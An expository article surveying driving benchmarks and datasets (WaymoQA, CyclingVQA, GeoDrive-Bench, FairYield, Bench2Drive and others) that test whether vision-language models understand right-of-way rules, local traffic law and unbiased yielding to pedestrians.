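A driving system needs to predict what people will do, including those who break the rules, and recorded behaviour is the right answer key for that task, but not for deciding what the ego vehicle should do. A dataset could store both what people did and what the rules required. Waymo's data includes positions, lights and stop signs, so a program could check at least some of the priority rules, using formulas like those written for German intersections, and mark the scenes in which behaviour and law differ. Those scenes would make the best test questions,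 because a model that has only learned to copy drivers would get them wrong.

This problem affects VLADBench less because people wrote its right-of-way answers instead of deriving them from the cars' movements. The accuracy of those answers depends on how well the annotators knew the law of the country where each scene was recorded.

### Ordinary and dangerous scenes

Correct answers in *WaymoQA* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2025) depend mostly on what would be safe. The researchers took recordings of rare situations from another Waymo dataset and kept those that matched one of 47 types of pre-crash situation defined by the US road safety agency, NHTSA. Driving experts then wrote about 35,000 questions and answers, and other experts checked them. The test questions have four options, and the models see the scene from eight cameras around the car.

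The questions on videos are mostly about what happened, and some are about who was responsible. In one, the answer is that a grey car was responsible because it changed lanes abruptly without keeping a safe distance. The questions on single images cover which actions were possible at that moment, which would have been safest and what might have happened if the driver had chosen differently. This means a bad decision by the recorded driver doesn't have to be the correct answer.

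The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Images, ordinary | Images, safety-critical | Videos, ordinary | Videos, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.7 | 64.5 | 79.1 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 71.2 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.1 | 61.1 | 72.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned | 74.9 | 71.2 | 76.0 | 65.0 |
| Human experts | 96.1 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 |

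Part of the gap arises because the two groups contain different questions. For example, only the safety-critical group includes questions about when the danger in a video begins, and GPT-5.2 got 49.0% of those right. Both groups include questions about understanding a scene, and on these its accuracy fell by less, from 73.1% to 68.4% on images and from 76.3% to 65.5% on videos. Yu and colleagues also adjusted the wrong options so that models without special training would score roughly between 30% and 70%. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would misjudge a dangerous street.

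Questions about right of way belong to the scene-understanding category and have no separate score. Yu and colleagues don't count mixed interactions either, but one of their examples clearly includes one. In it, a person with a dog is standing beside a vehicle parked on the right shoulder, and a blue car is coming the other way. The correct decision is to wait until the person walks off or gets back into the vehicle.

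The fine-tuned Qwen model detected the pedestrian and correctly chose to wait, but it went wrong on the next questions, which were about an oncoming blue car. It placed the car on the wrong side of a white vehicle ahead, then answered that it was safe to stop but also possible to move left. Yu and colleagues trace the error to directions given from another vehicle's point of view, so it may not reflect a failure to grasp the rule against driving into oncoming traffic.

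They also measured how often models got both halves of such a pair right. GPT-5.2 scored 67.8% when each answer counted separately and 60.9% when both had to be correct. The fine-tuned model scored 72.8% and 70.4%.

### The view from a bicycle

A driver turning across a cycle lane has to recognise the lane and know whether cyclists may use it. In *From Steering to Pedalling*, Nakka and Nakka (2026) tested whether models can read signs and lanes from a cyclist's position. They tested about 30 models (they report "31+") on CyclingVQA, a benchmark of 2,009 questions about 695 photographs taken in Munich.

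| Model | All eight tasks | Which lane is for cyclists? | May a cyclist use this lane? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.8% | 72.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.6% | 59.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 76.2% | 58.0% | 80.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 67.0% | 56.1% | 70.4% |
| Dolphins 7B | 36.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| Random guessing | 34.3% | 36.9% | 51.2% |

Cosmos-Reason2 scored highest of the six models that Nakka and Nakka class as driving models, and Dolphins scored lowest. Dolphins dates from 2023, so its age may explain much of its low score. Age doesn't explain why Cosmos-Reason2 scored nine points lower than Qwen3-VL 8B, which came out a month earlier. Training on views from cars apparently doesn't carry over well to a cyclist's view.

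Models often recognised a sign but matched it to the wrong lane, sometimes because they relied on the pole's position. This mistake could lead a car to predict that no cyclist would be coming along the lane it was about to cross.

None of the eight tasks in CyclingVQA is about yielding. Nakka and Nakka took most of the photographs when traffic was light, to protect people's privacy, and few show cyclists, pedestrians and cars getting in each other's way. Good scores mean that a model can read the signs, which is only the first step towards yielding correctly to a cyclist.

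### Yielding and "what if" questions in training data

Developers now label yielding decisions directly in the data that driving models learn from. *DriveFoundry* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at the car maker Xiaomi. Its labels for what a car does include "Yield" and "Proceed with Priority". The system links each decision to the facts that influenced it, and records when each fact mattered and whether it was a reason for the decision or a limit on it. These facts must be specific, such as "the pedestrian is entering the ego vehicle's path" rather than just "pedestrian".

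The left turn at the all-way stop described at the beginning would fit this format well. Car A's route is a reason to turn left, but A has to wait until the oncoming car B has passed and the pedestrian has left A's path. Each of these constraints would have its own "Yield" entry with its own end time, so the record can represent an interaction with both a vehicle and a pedestrian without merging the two duties.

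The "what if" questions come in two forms. In the first, annotators change a fact, for instance by removing B, and ask whether an action becomes possible or preferable. In the second, they keep the scene the same and compare actions, such as waiting at the line and creeping forward. A model trained only on recordings would learn that A waited, but not which of the two road users A was waiting for.

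Yao and colleagues' dataset also addresses unlawful driving more directly than the other datasets. They rate each possible path, including the one the driver actually took, for problems with safety, comfort, efficiency, rule compliance and route following. A recorded driver who pushed in ahead of a pedestrian can therefore appear in the data as an example of what not to do.

These ratings introduce new sources of error. Nobody can observe what would have happened if A had crept forward, so the answer has to come from rules, a simulation or a human reviewer. Software also drafts the decision labels, partly from the gaps between vehicles and the state of the lights, and a vision-language model and human reviewers then correct them. If a reviewer misses a driver who went first without having priority, the model may learn to treat that behavior as proceeding with priority.

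Adding all of these tasks to training cut the path-prediction error of the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, by about 54%. The tasks also included detecting objects, predicting future images and rating paths, so this figure doesn't show how much the yielding labels or the "what if" questions contributed. Yao and colleagues could test this by retraining the model without those labels and questions and comparing how the two versions behave in scenes where they have to give way.

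## GeoDrive-Bench: the same scene under six countries' rules

VLADBench's sample question about a left turn doesn't name a country, though the answer differs between California and China. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026), published in June, leaves the country out on purpose. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions on street scenes from China, Japan, Singapore, the UK, India and the US. A model has to infer the country from clues such as number plates, signs and the side of the road traffic drives on, and then apply the local rule.

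The questions come in four types. Perception questions are about what is in the scene, prediction questions about what will happen next, and planning questions about what the ego vehicle should do. Region questions are about the country's rules in general, and the answer doesn't have to be visible in the picture. The researchers don't report how many questions concern right of way. Of the six examples in their appendix, three are about number plates, two about school signs and one about all-way stops.

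### How the researchers made the questions

Ma and colleagues listed 13 situations in which countries differ in law, in how strictly drivers follow it, or in road layout. The situations include turning on red, pedestrian crossings without lights, roundabouts and approaching ambulances. The researchers searched six public datasets for matching scenes and generated about 17,000 questions, many with wrong options that would be right in another country.

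A model then checked whether each question depended on the country. It kept the scene the same, replaced the local rule with the matching rule from each of the other five countries, and worked out the answer again. If the answer never changed, the researchers dropped the question. This check and a basic quality filter left 5,873 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that 11% of those had the wrong answer marked as correct, and people reviewed the borderline cases. On a sample, Claude had agreed with human experts 91% of the time, so some errors probably remain.

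A question passes the check if even one other country's rule changes the answer. A question therefore passes if drivers must wait in five countries and may go in the sixth, but a model that always waits is still right in five of the six.

### Turning on red

For example, the ego vehicle is at a red light and wants to make the turn that doesn't cross oncoming traffic. There are no extra signs, and nobody is on the crosswalk or approaching from the side. According to the benchmark's own summary of the rules, the lawful action is:

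| Country | Turn | On red |
|---|---|---|
| US | Right | Generally allowed after a full stop, but states and localities differ |
| China | Right | Generally allowed, if the driver yields to pedestrians and other traffic |
| UK | Left | Wait |
| Japan | Left | Wait |
| Singapore | Left | Wait, unless a sign allows the turn after a full stop |
| India | Left | Unclear |

India's case is unclear because the benchmark contains two versions of its rule. In the list of situations, which the researchers used to find scenes and check questions, drivers must wait unless a sign allows the turn. In the handbook they gave the models, drivers may turn unless a sign forbids it. A model could therefore follow the rule it was given and still get the question wrong.

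A model could also get most of this example right just from the side of the road traffic drives on, without recognising the country. Traffic keeps right in the US and China, which allow the turn, and left in the UK, Japan and Singapore, which don't.

If a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, the car has to wait in all six countries. A question about what the car should do would fail the check for country differences, and the researchers would drop it. The check therefore tends to remove scenes where all six countries require the driver to yield.

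At crossings without lights, the six countries differ more in habit than in law. The expected action for India combines the two: "Yield by law; in practice slow and assert with mixed traffic." Some questions taken from recorded drives also mix law with habit.

### Results with and without the rule

Ma and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They left out closed models because outsiders can't inspect or retrain them. The results therefore can't show how well the leading models of late 2026 know local rules.

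The table shows overall accuracy with three kinds of prompt. In the first, the model answers directly. In the second, it reasons in steps, starting by guessing the country and recalling its rule. In the third, it receives the relevant rule, without the country's name, and reasons from the rule.

| Model | Direct answer | Free reasoning | Rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 57.4% | 77.2% |
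| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 58.5% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.9% | 54.6% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 50.5% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.9% | 51.8% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.5% | 47.0% | 63.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2% | 43.2% | 57.1% |

Accuracy differs widely between countries, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0% of the US perception questions correctly but only 16.4% of the Japanese ones, which is below chance. Many of the Japanese questions are about road signs, and Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, a shape that means "give way" in the other five countries. A car that confused the two could roll through a junction where it has to stop. With the relevant rule in the prompt, the model's score on these questions rose to 82.4%.

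Free reasoning lowered the scores of five of the seven models. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on British planning questions fell from 63.1% to 35.8%. The researchers suggest that a model reasoning without the right rule builds on its wrong assumptions about the region. When the models had the rule, they also reasoned in steps and did much better, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

In another test, the researchers replaced the correct rule with one from a different section of the same country's handbook. Scores on perception questions fell from 88.3% to 62.7% for InternVL3-8B and from 85.0% to 60.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models rely on whatever rule they receive without checking it against the scene.

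The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Across all four types of question, InternVL3, Qwen3-VL and Gemma3 scored about 57% or 58% with the wrong rule, one to four points below their scores when answering directly without any rule. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the correct rule. A rule from another section will often be irrelevant and easy to ignore, so a harder test would supply another country's rule on the same subject, which is what a car would use if it mistook one country for another.

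### Which mistakes the models made

The researchers sorted about 500 wrong answers from InternVL3-8B and a retrained version of it into four groups: misreading the image, mistaking the country, not knowing or applying the local rule, and faulty reasoning. Not knowing or applying the local rule accounted for 84% of the original model's sampled errors in Japan, 77% in India and 69% in China.

In one example, the model had to choose which kind of junction control is especially common in the country shown. It recognised the US from the palm trees, the English signs and a Circle K shop. It then reasoned that many American junctions have traffic lights, and rejected the correct answer, all-way stops.

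Of the four steps described at the beginning, this failure occurs in selecting the right rule. However, the researchers classified the errors from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also never tested a prompt that gave only the country's name. Such a test would show directly whether the model knew the rule but failed to connect it with the picture. It would also be closer to real driving, since a robotaxi normally knows which country it is in.

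### Answering without the image

Ma and colleagues tested how much the models relied on the pictures by removing them and telling the models to answer from general knowledge.

| Model | Image | No image | Rule and image | Rule, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 45.5% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 77.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 47.2% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
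| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.2% | 40.5% | 57.1% | 57.3% |

Gemma3-12B still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, well above chance. The researchers attribute part of such scores to a tendency to choose cautious actions, such as slowing down or yielding, which are often correct in prediction and planning questions.

GeoDrive-Bench doesn't report separate no-image scores for each type of question, but LLaVA's results support the paper's explanation. LLaVA came last overall, and its score hardly changed without the image. Yet it averaged about 75% on planning questions across the six countries, the third-best result of the seven models. A model that barely uses the image can apparently still do well on questions about what the car should do.

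The last column also changes how to interpret the gains from supplying a rule. InternVL3 did better with the rule and no image (65.5%) than with the image and no rule (61.0%), so for many questions the rule must come close to stating the answer. If the rule is that private cars have blue plates with white characters, a model can answer a question about plates without seeing one.

The cautious-answer problem affects any test in which "yield" is usually right. Suppose the ego vehicle should yield in 80 of 100 scenes and go in the other 20. A model that always yields scores 80%. A second model that is right in three quarters of the yield scenes and three quarters of the go scenes scores 75%, even though only it can tell them apart. Averaging the accuracy on the two kinds of scene corrects this, giving the first model 50% and the second 75%. Right-of-way benchmarks should therefore report accuracy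 separately for yield scenes and go scenes, along with the score models get without seeing the images.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with a different default answer. In the dataset it started from, 78.6% of the answers about the ego vehicle's next movement were "Going Straight", so a model could score over 70% by always choosing it. Xie, Kong and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers. On the new set, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with the original images and 24.0% with black ones, both near chance. On open-ended questions, which another language model graded, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when the images were black. A newer model could also score well on an unbalanced test by always giving the most common answer.

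### DriveOPD: training a model to remember the handbook

Ma and colleagues also developed a training method, DriveOPD, so that a model could apply local rules without having them in its prompt. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student:

1. The student receives the picture and the question, and writes out its reasoning and answer.
2. The teacher receives the same picture and question, plus the country's whole handbook. The researchers replace the country's name with "this country" so that the teacher can't simply rely on the name.
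3. The teacher goes through the student's text and calculates, at each point, how likely it would have been to write each possible next word or part of a word.
4. The training program adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays unchanged.
5. The process repeats for every question in the benchmark. Afterwards, the student answers without the handbook.

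The measure of the difference in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible next word, it multiplies the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, and then adds up the results. For example, the teacher may have read that Japan's triangular sign means "stop" and give that word a probability of 0.9 and "yield" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8:

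0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.35 − 0.21 = 1.14

If training moves the student to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to 0.23. It reaches zero when the two agree.

DriveOPD raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score from 57.9% to 75.7% and InternVL3-8B's from 61.0% to 77.3%. Both models then did at least as well without the rule as they had originally done with it. Qwen's score on Japanese perception questions rose from 16.4% to 97.2%, but its score on Japanese region questions rose only from 26.7% to 28.1%.

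These gains may not carry over to new questions, because the researchers trained the models on all 5,053 test questions. The training didn't use the marked answers, but the teacher model had the handbook and could often produce them, so the student model may have learned the answers to these questions. In the printed examples, its answers cite the handbook's section numbers, which weren't in its prompt. A fairer test would keep some scenes and types of question out of the training.

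The trained models were also less affected by wrong rules, which the researchers count as an advantage. But the retrained Qwen model scored 81.3% on perception questions with the right rule and 82.1% with the wrong one, so it may have been ignoring the rule. A model that ignores the rule it is given would be hard to correct through its prompt if the law changed.

### DriveReg: looking up the rule while driving

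DriveReg, which Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, developed, looks up the rules for each decision instead of learning them in advance:

1. GPT-4o examines the camera images and the planned direction, describes the scene and writes a search query.
2. A search program finds the most relevant paragraphs in the local laws, driver's manuals and court cases, and then the most relevant sentences within them.
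3. GPT-4o checks each possible action, such as turning right or slowing down, against the retrieved rules. An action is compliant if it breaks no mandatory rule, and safe if it also follows the advisory guidelines.
4. The system keeps only the actions that pass both checks.

Engineers load the documents for the city where the car is driving, so DriveReg doesn't have to infer the country. The researchers tested it on 360 scenes described in words and 140 recorded ones from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. In the hard written scenes, which combined several rules or involved unusual local ones, GPT-4o correctly judged whether an action was legal 86% of the time on its own, 95% with the retrieved rules and 99% as part of DriveReg. On recorded scenes, DriveReg raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 86% to 94% in Boston, from 91% to 95% in Los Angeles and from 84% to 91% in Singapore. Some of the remaining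 errors came from misreading the images, such as mistaking a solid lane line for a broken one.

Because the system judges each action separately, it can also lose points for being too cautious. In an earlier version of the work, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the example of a stopped school bus on a divided road in Massachusetts, where drivers may pass. Without the retrieved rule, the language model wrongly judged that the car had to stop.

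One example meant to show that DriveReg adapts to different countries is less convincing. Right turns on red are often legal in the US, and DriveReg correctly rejects one in Singapore. But people in Singapore drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic. The equivalent of the American turn is a left turn on red, which Singapore allows at some junctions.

### Which method suits a car better

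The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because the tests and models differ. DriveReg's main strength is that engineers can update it by replacing a document and can see which rule it used for each decision. *MILD* (2026) describes a system that mediates between a driver and a car. That system also keeps traffic rules in a separate store, because they change often and storing them only in a model's parameters would make maintenance "brittle and expensive". After a change like the British one in 2022, a DriveOPD model would probably need retraining.

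DriveOPD's advantage is speed, since the model doesn't have to search for a rule or read it. DriveReg takes about one second per decision, or two if it explains its reasoning. At that speed, DriveReg can help decide whether to turn on red but is too slow to react to a pedestrian who steps into the road. Another part of the car's software would have to handle those cases.

Retrieval can also find the wrong rule. A search about roadworks might return general speed limits instead of the special rules for work zones. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting one model, Qwen3-8B, to list a driver's duties in scenes from Chinese roads. They scored each list by how many words it shared with a list written by people, with 1 as a perfect match. For things the driver must do, the model scored 0.23 without help, 0.27 after fine-tuning on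 the text of the law and 0.36 with ordinary retrieval.

The paper's own method reached 0.73. The method labels each legal provision with the conditions under which it applies, and retrieves it only if the scene meets all of them. This is good evidence that careful retrieval works better than ordinary retrieval, but it doesn't show whether it works better than DriveOPD, which trains a model on driving questions rather than on the text of the law.

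Neither DriveOPD nor DriveReg has been shown to make a car yield. DriveOPD only answered questions, and a person drove the car when DriveReg ran in Los Angeles. Jian and colleagues used their rules to check actual driving by 20 automated systems at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among simulated road users, and more than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic and pedestrians on crosswalks. The researchers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the failure rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

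## FairYield: whether a model yields equally to different pedestrians

Whether a driver has to yield to a pedestrian depends on where the pedestrian is and what they are doing, not on their gender, religion or skin colour. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called FairYield to test whether models treat pedestrians equally regardless of such traits.

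Equal treatment is easier to test than correct treatment because the tester doesn't have to determine what the law requires. If a model stops for a man but not for a woman in the same situation, it has treated them unequally, whatever the local rule is.

Some attributes justify extra care. A wheelchair user or an older person may need longer to cross and be less able to get out of the way. A blind person can't see the car coming, and a child may misjudge its speed. A driver who notices this should be more willing to stop. Gender, ethnicity, religion, skin tone and wealth give no reason to stop more or less often. FairYield counts any statistically significant difference as bias, including a higher stop rate for blind pedestrians, which would be good driving.

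### How human drivers treat different pedestrians

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent three Black and three White men to a marked crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. (A journal version followed in 2015.) The men were in their 20s, had similar builds and wore identical clothes. They took turns walking up to the kerb, facing the traffic and waiting for a car to stop. The results cover 88 attempts:

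| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| First car stopped | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| Two or more cars passed first | 22.2% | 45.2% |
| Average number of cars that passed | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Average wait | 7.4 s | 9.8 s |

The difference for the first car could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap came from the cars behind it, and the researchers suggest that these drivers may have copied the one in front. The men also stayed on the kerb, and Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law.

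*Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) added female pedestrians and tested another Portland intersection before and after the city marked a crosswalk there. Before the change, the first car stopped in only 9 of 319 trials, too few to show much about bias. Afterwards, the first car stopped for 59% of White and 49% of Black pedestrians, and for 61% of women and 51% of men.

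Black pedestrians had waited 32% longer in the first experiment, but waiting times did not differ by race in this one. However, drivers stopped closer to Black pedestrians. Of the cars that stopped for Black men, 71% went past the painted stop line, compared with 48% for White men.

In Las Vegas, Courtney Coughenour and colleagues also studied pedestrians who were already in the road (*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes*, 2017). They had one Black and one White woman cross in a richer and a poorer neighbourhood. In the richer one, significantly more cars drove through the crosswalk while the Black woman was in their half of the road than while the White woman was. Overall, 20.6% of drivers failed to yield to the Black woman in the crosswalk, compared with 2.9% for the White woman, according to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *UNLV Study Finds That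 Motorists Are Less Likely to Yield*. Because the study used only one woman of each race, drivers may have reacted to some other difference between the two. Pastrick (2020) reported that in a later Las Vegas study of 461 cars, drivers yielded to White pedestrians 31% of the time and to others 25% of the time.

In *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues filmed ordinary pedestrians at two intersections in Austin, Texas, and analysed 2,767 encounters with vehicles. Drivers failed to yield in 12.5% of encounters with pedestrians whom the coders judged to be White, 16.2% with those judged to be Brown and 16.9% with those judged to be Black. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, including whether the pedestrian was crossing unlawfully, drivers were still about 22% more likely to fail to yield to Black and Brown pedestrians than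 to White ones, and 85% more likely to fail to yield to people over 40 than to younger people. They were 113% more likely to fail to yield to people who looked homeless, but that estimate is based on only about 58 encounters.

There is less evidence on disability, and it doesn't show the same pattern. Goddard and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians carrying a cane. Haddad and colleagues cite an English study that found no significant difference for people with a wheelchair or walking stick.

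### One scene, many pedestrians

FairYield tests language models with what its developers call an "All Else Being Equal" test. They prepared the scenes in four steps:

1. They collected 23,812 street images with one labelled pedestrian each, and picked out 3,346 in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame.
2. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL described each image in up to five sentences. The prompt told it to explain the traffic to the driver and focus on the pedestrian's movements and attempts to cross.
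3. The researchers removed mentions of gender and dropped descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157.
4. They made copies of each description, each with a different detail about the pedestrian, and kept the original for comparison.

| Attribute | Labels |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female, unclear |
| Ethnicity | White, Black, Hispanic, Indian, Asian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, unknown |
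| Skin tone | Fair white, medium, brown, very dark brown, not clearly defined |
| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Sikh, unclear |
| Socio-economic status | Wealthy, not well off, unclear |
| Disability | Paralysed, wheelchair user, amputee, blind, deaf, nonspeaking, autistic, Down syndrome, ADHD, able-bodied, nondisabled, normal, unknown |
| Age | Child, teenager, young, adult, middle-aged, old, older adult, elderly, unknown |

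They also combined gender with ethnicity, age or disability. For each description, they calculated how likely the model was to give each answer and counted the more likely answer as its decision.

Yoldas and colleagues compared pairs of labels with a chi-square test, which measures how far the numbers of stops are from those expected if the label made no difference. With 3,157 scenes per label, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men, a difference of about 32 scenes. The chi-square value is about 6.5, above the threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level, so this small difference is probably real.

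| Model | Median stop rate | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | About 70% | Women 61%, gender not mentioned 92%, paralysed people 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Almost 100% | Paralysed people 95%, all other disability labels at least 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Almost 100% | Women 98%, men 97%; lower for several disability and age labels |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | Slightly higher for Jewish than for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians |

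Qwen-3 was by far the most biased. Its stop rate varied significantly with all seven attributes, including skin tone and socio-economic status, and differed between almost every pair of labels. It stopped least often for women, whereas the drivers in Portland and Austin yielded more often to women than to men. Most differences for GPT-4o were not significant, and those that were could be as small as half a percentage point.

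The other three models may look fairer than they are. Every scene contains someone about to cross, so a model that always stops gets a perfect result. The method also hides changes in confidence. If mentioning a pedestrian's religion lowered GPT-4o's probability of stopping from 99% to 60%, it would still stop, but a model close to 50% could change its decision after a very small shift. Comparing the probabilities would show the size of each shift.

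### Why disability stood out

All four language models stopped less often for a pedestrian described as paralysed, making disability the most consistent bias. Yoldas and colleagues point out that Qwen-3's results are consistent with society's discrimination against disabled people, which the model could have learned from its training text.

The wording of the scenes may also have contributed. The original images showed people about to cross, many of them presumably on foot. If a description has someone stepping off the kerb and then adds that they are paralysed, a model may conclude that they won't move. Llama-3.1's results fit this explanation, because it stopped for wheelchair users at least 99.6% of the time and so seems to have reacted to the word "paralysed" rather than to limited mobility.

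This can't explain all of Qwen-3's results, because some of its lowest stop rates were for people described as nonspeaking or having ADHD, and neither condition prevents anyone from walking into the road. Disability also had 13 labels and gender only three, so a low score was more likely to turn up somewhere under disability.

The worst result in the text test is that the model stopped for only 10% of paralysed pedestrians. Drivers owe these pedestrians extra care, but the model stopped for them much less often than for anyone else. It doesn't seem to have learned this from human drivers, since the studies on canes and wheelchairs found that drivers yielded to disabled people at least as often as to others.

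### Judging pedestrians in pictures

It is hard to find photographs that are identical except for the pedestrian. For vision-language models, the researchers therefore used a "Self-Consistency" test, in which the model under test supplies all the labels itself:

1. The model sees one of the 23,812 images and judges whether the pedestrian intends to cross, and whether stopping is both necessary and enough for them to cross safely. Only images with a "yes" to both go further.
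2. In a separate prompt, the model acts as a driving assistant and answers the question "Should the autonomous vehicle stop? Yes or No."
3. In further prompts, it picks the pedestrian's most likely gender, religion and so on from the same lists as before.
4. The researchers compare how often the model stopped for each group.

GPT-4o refused to answer the questions about personal characteristics, so the researchers had to leave it out. They note that such safeguards can make it harder to check a model for bias.

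| Model | Median stop rate | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 30% | Women 35%, men 28% |
| SPHINX 13B | 15% | Black and Southeast Asian 20%; White, Hispanic and East Asian 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8% | Fair white skin 7%, brown 6%, very dark 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 1% | Indian 50%, most others below 4% |

The low stop rates are more alarming than the differences between pedestrians. The models mostly answered that the car shouldn't stop, even though they had just answered that it needed to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. A car that followed LLaVA-NeXT's answers would almost never yield.

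The paper's title suggests that models can inherit the biases of human drivers, and Qwen2.5-VL's results on skin tone are the best evidence for this. SPHINX's results are evidence against it, because the model stopped twice as often for people it classified as Black as for those it classified as White. LLaVA-NeXT's rate for Indian pedestrians has no counterpart in the American field experiments and may be based on a small number of images.

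None of these differences is firm evidence that the models reacted to the attribute itself. A person in shadow or far from the car may look darker and may also seem less urgent to stop for, so a model that considered only distance and lighting could appear biased by skin tone. Yoldas and colleagues accept that this test is less robust than the one for text and that the rest of the scene may influence its results.

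### Whether a real car would behave this way

No model in FairYield controlled a car. Each gave a single answer about one moment, while a driving system approaching a crossing can update its decision many times a second, so a wrong answer in one frame might only delay braking slightly. A yes-or-no answer also can't reveal the kind of bias seen in Portland, where drivers stopped for Black pedestrians but came closer to them.

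A real car may also never receive the information that changed the answers. In modular software, the planner might get only the position and speed of an object labelled "pedestrian", and nothing about the person's religion or income. The text results matter most for systems in which one model describes the scene and another decides what to do. Yoldas and colleagues reply that such descriptions can include personal details nobody asked for. While they were preparing their scenes, Qwen3-VL mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times across 3,346 images. This is good evidence that descriptions can include gender, but it doesn't show that a system would often learn that someone is Sikh or has ADHD.

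End-to-end driving models can react to a pedestrian's appearance without describing it in words, and could pick up bias from the driving they copy. In UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias* (2025), study leader Chandra Bhat predicted that a driverless car trained on the study's footage would yield less to men, people with darker skin and people who look homeless. FairYield doesn't test this, because its models were general-purpose and had learned mostly from text and images rather than recorded driving.

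The sample of models is also limited. Apart from GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, they have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers chose small models partly because larger ones are hard to run inside a car. The leading models of late 2026 might do better, and so might the tested models if they could reason before answering.

Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that they used only text and still images, but argue that biases in the models create a significant risk for real cars unless developers act. They think even biases that human drivers don't share create this risk, because pedestrians who have to wait longer may become impatient and cross when it isn't safe.

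As one remedy, FairYield suggests removing personal details before the model decides. On average, the models stopped more often when a description contained no such details or called them "unclear", although Mistral stopped less often when gender was missing. Removing gender or religion would lose nothing relevant, since neither should affect the decision. But a filter that also turned "a blind pedestrian" into "a pedestrian" would remove a good reason for the car to wait.

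## Simulated driving: whether models yield when they control the car

A model that correctly answers "stop" still has to act on that answer in time, and closed-loop simulations test whether it does.

In a simulated drive, failing to apply a priority rule is easy to confuse with failing to avoid a collision. A car breaks a priority rule if it goes ahead of someone who has priority, even if the other driver brakes and nobody gets hurt. Hitting someone the car could have missed is a failure to avoid a collision, even if that person had no right to be there. Most simulated tests count collisions, so a car that takes someone else's priority without causing a collision usually passes.

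### How Bench2Drive scores a drive

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 44 traffic situations in the CARLA simulator, each with five routes in different towns and weather, for a total of 220 routes. Each route is about 150 m long and contains one situation, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, pedestrians crossing against the lights or an emergency vehicle approaching from behind.

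The success rate is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in the allotted time without an infraction. The driving score gives partial credit. For each route, it multiplies the percentage of the distance completed by a factor for every infraction:

driving score = route completion × factor 1 × factor 2 × …

The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle. The final score is the average over all routes.

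Suppose a car finishes its route but doesn't make way for an ambulance. It scores 100 × 0.70 = 70, and the route doesn't count as a success. If it also hits the ambulance, it scores 100 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 42. A car that only failed to yield on one route and drove nine others perfectly would have a driving score of 97 and a success rate of 90%.

The list of infractions has no penalty for failing to yield to an ordinary car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The next example is a left turn at a junction without signs or lights, where an oncoming car has priority:

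| What the ego vehicle does | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the oncoming car, then turns | 100 | Yes |
| Turns first and forces the oncoming car to brake | 100 | Yes |
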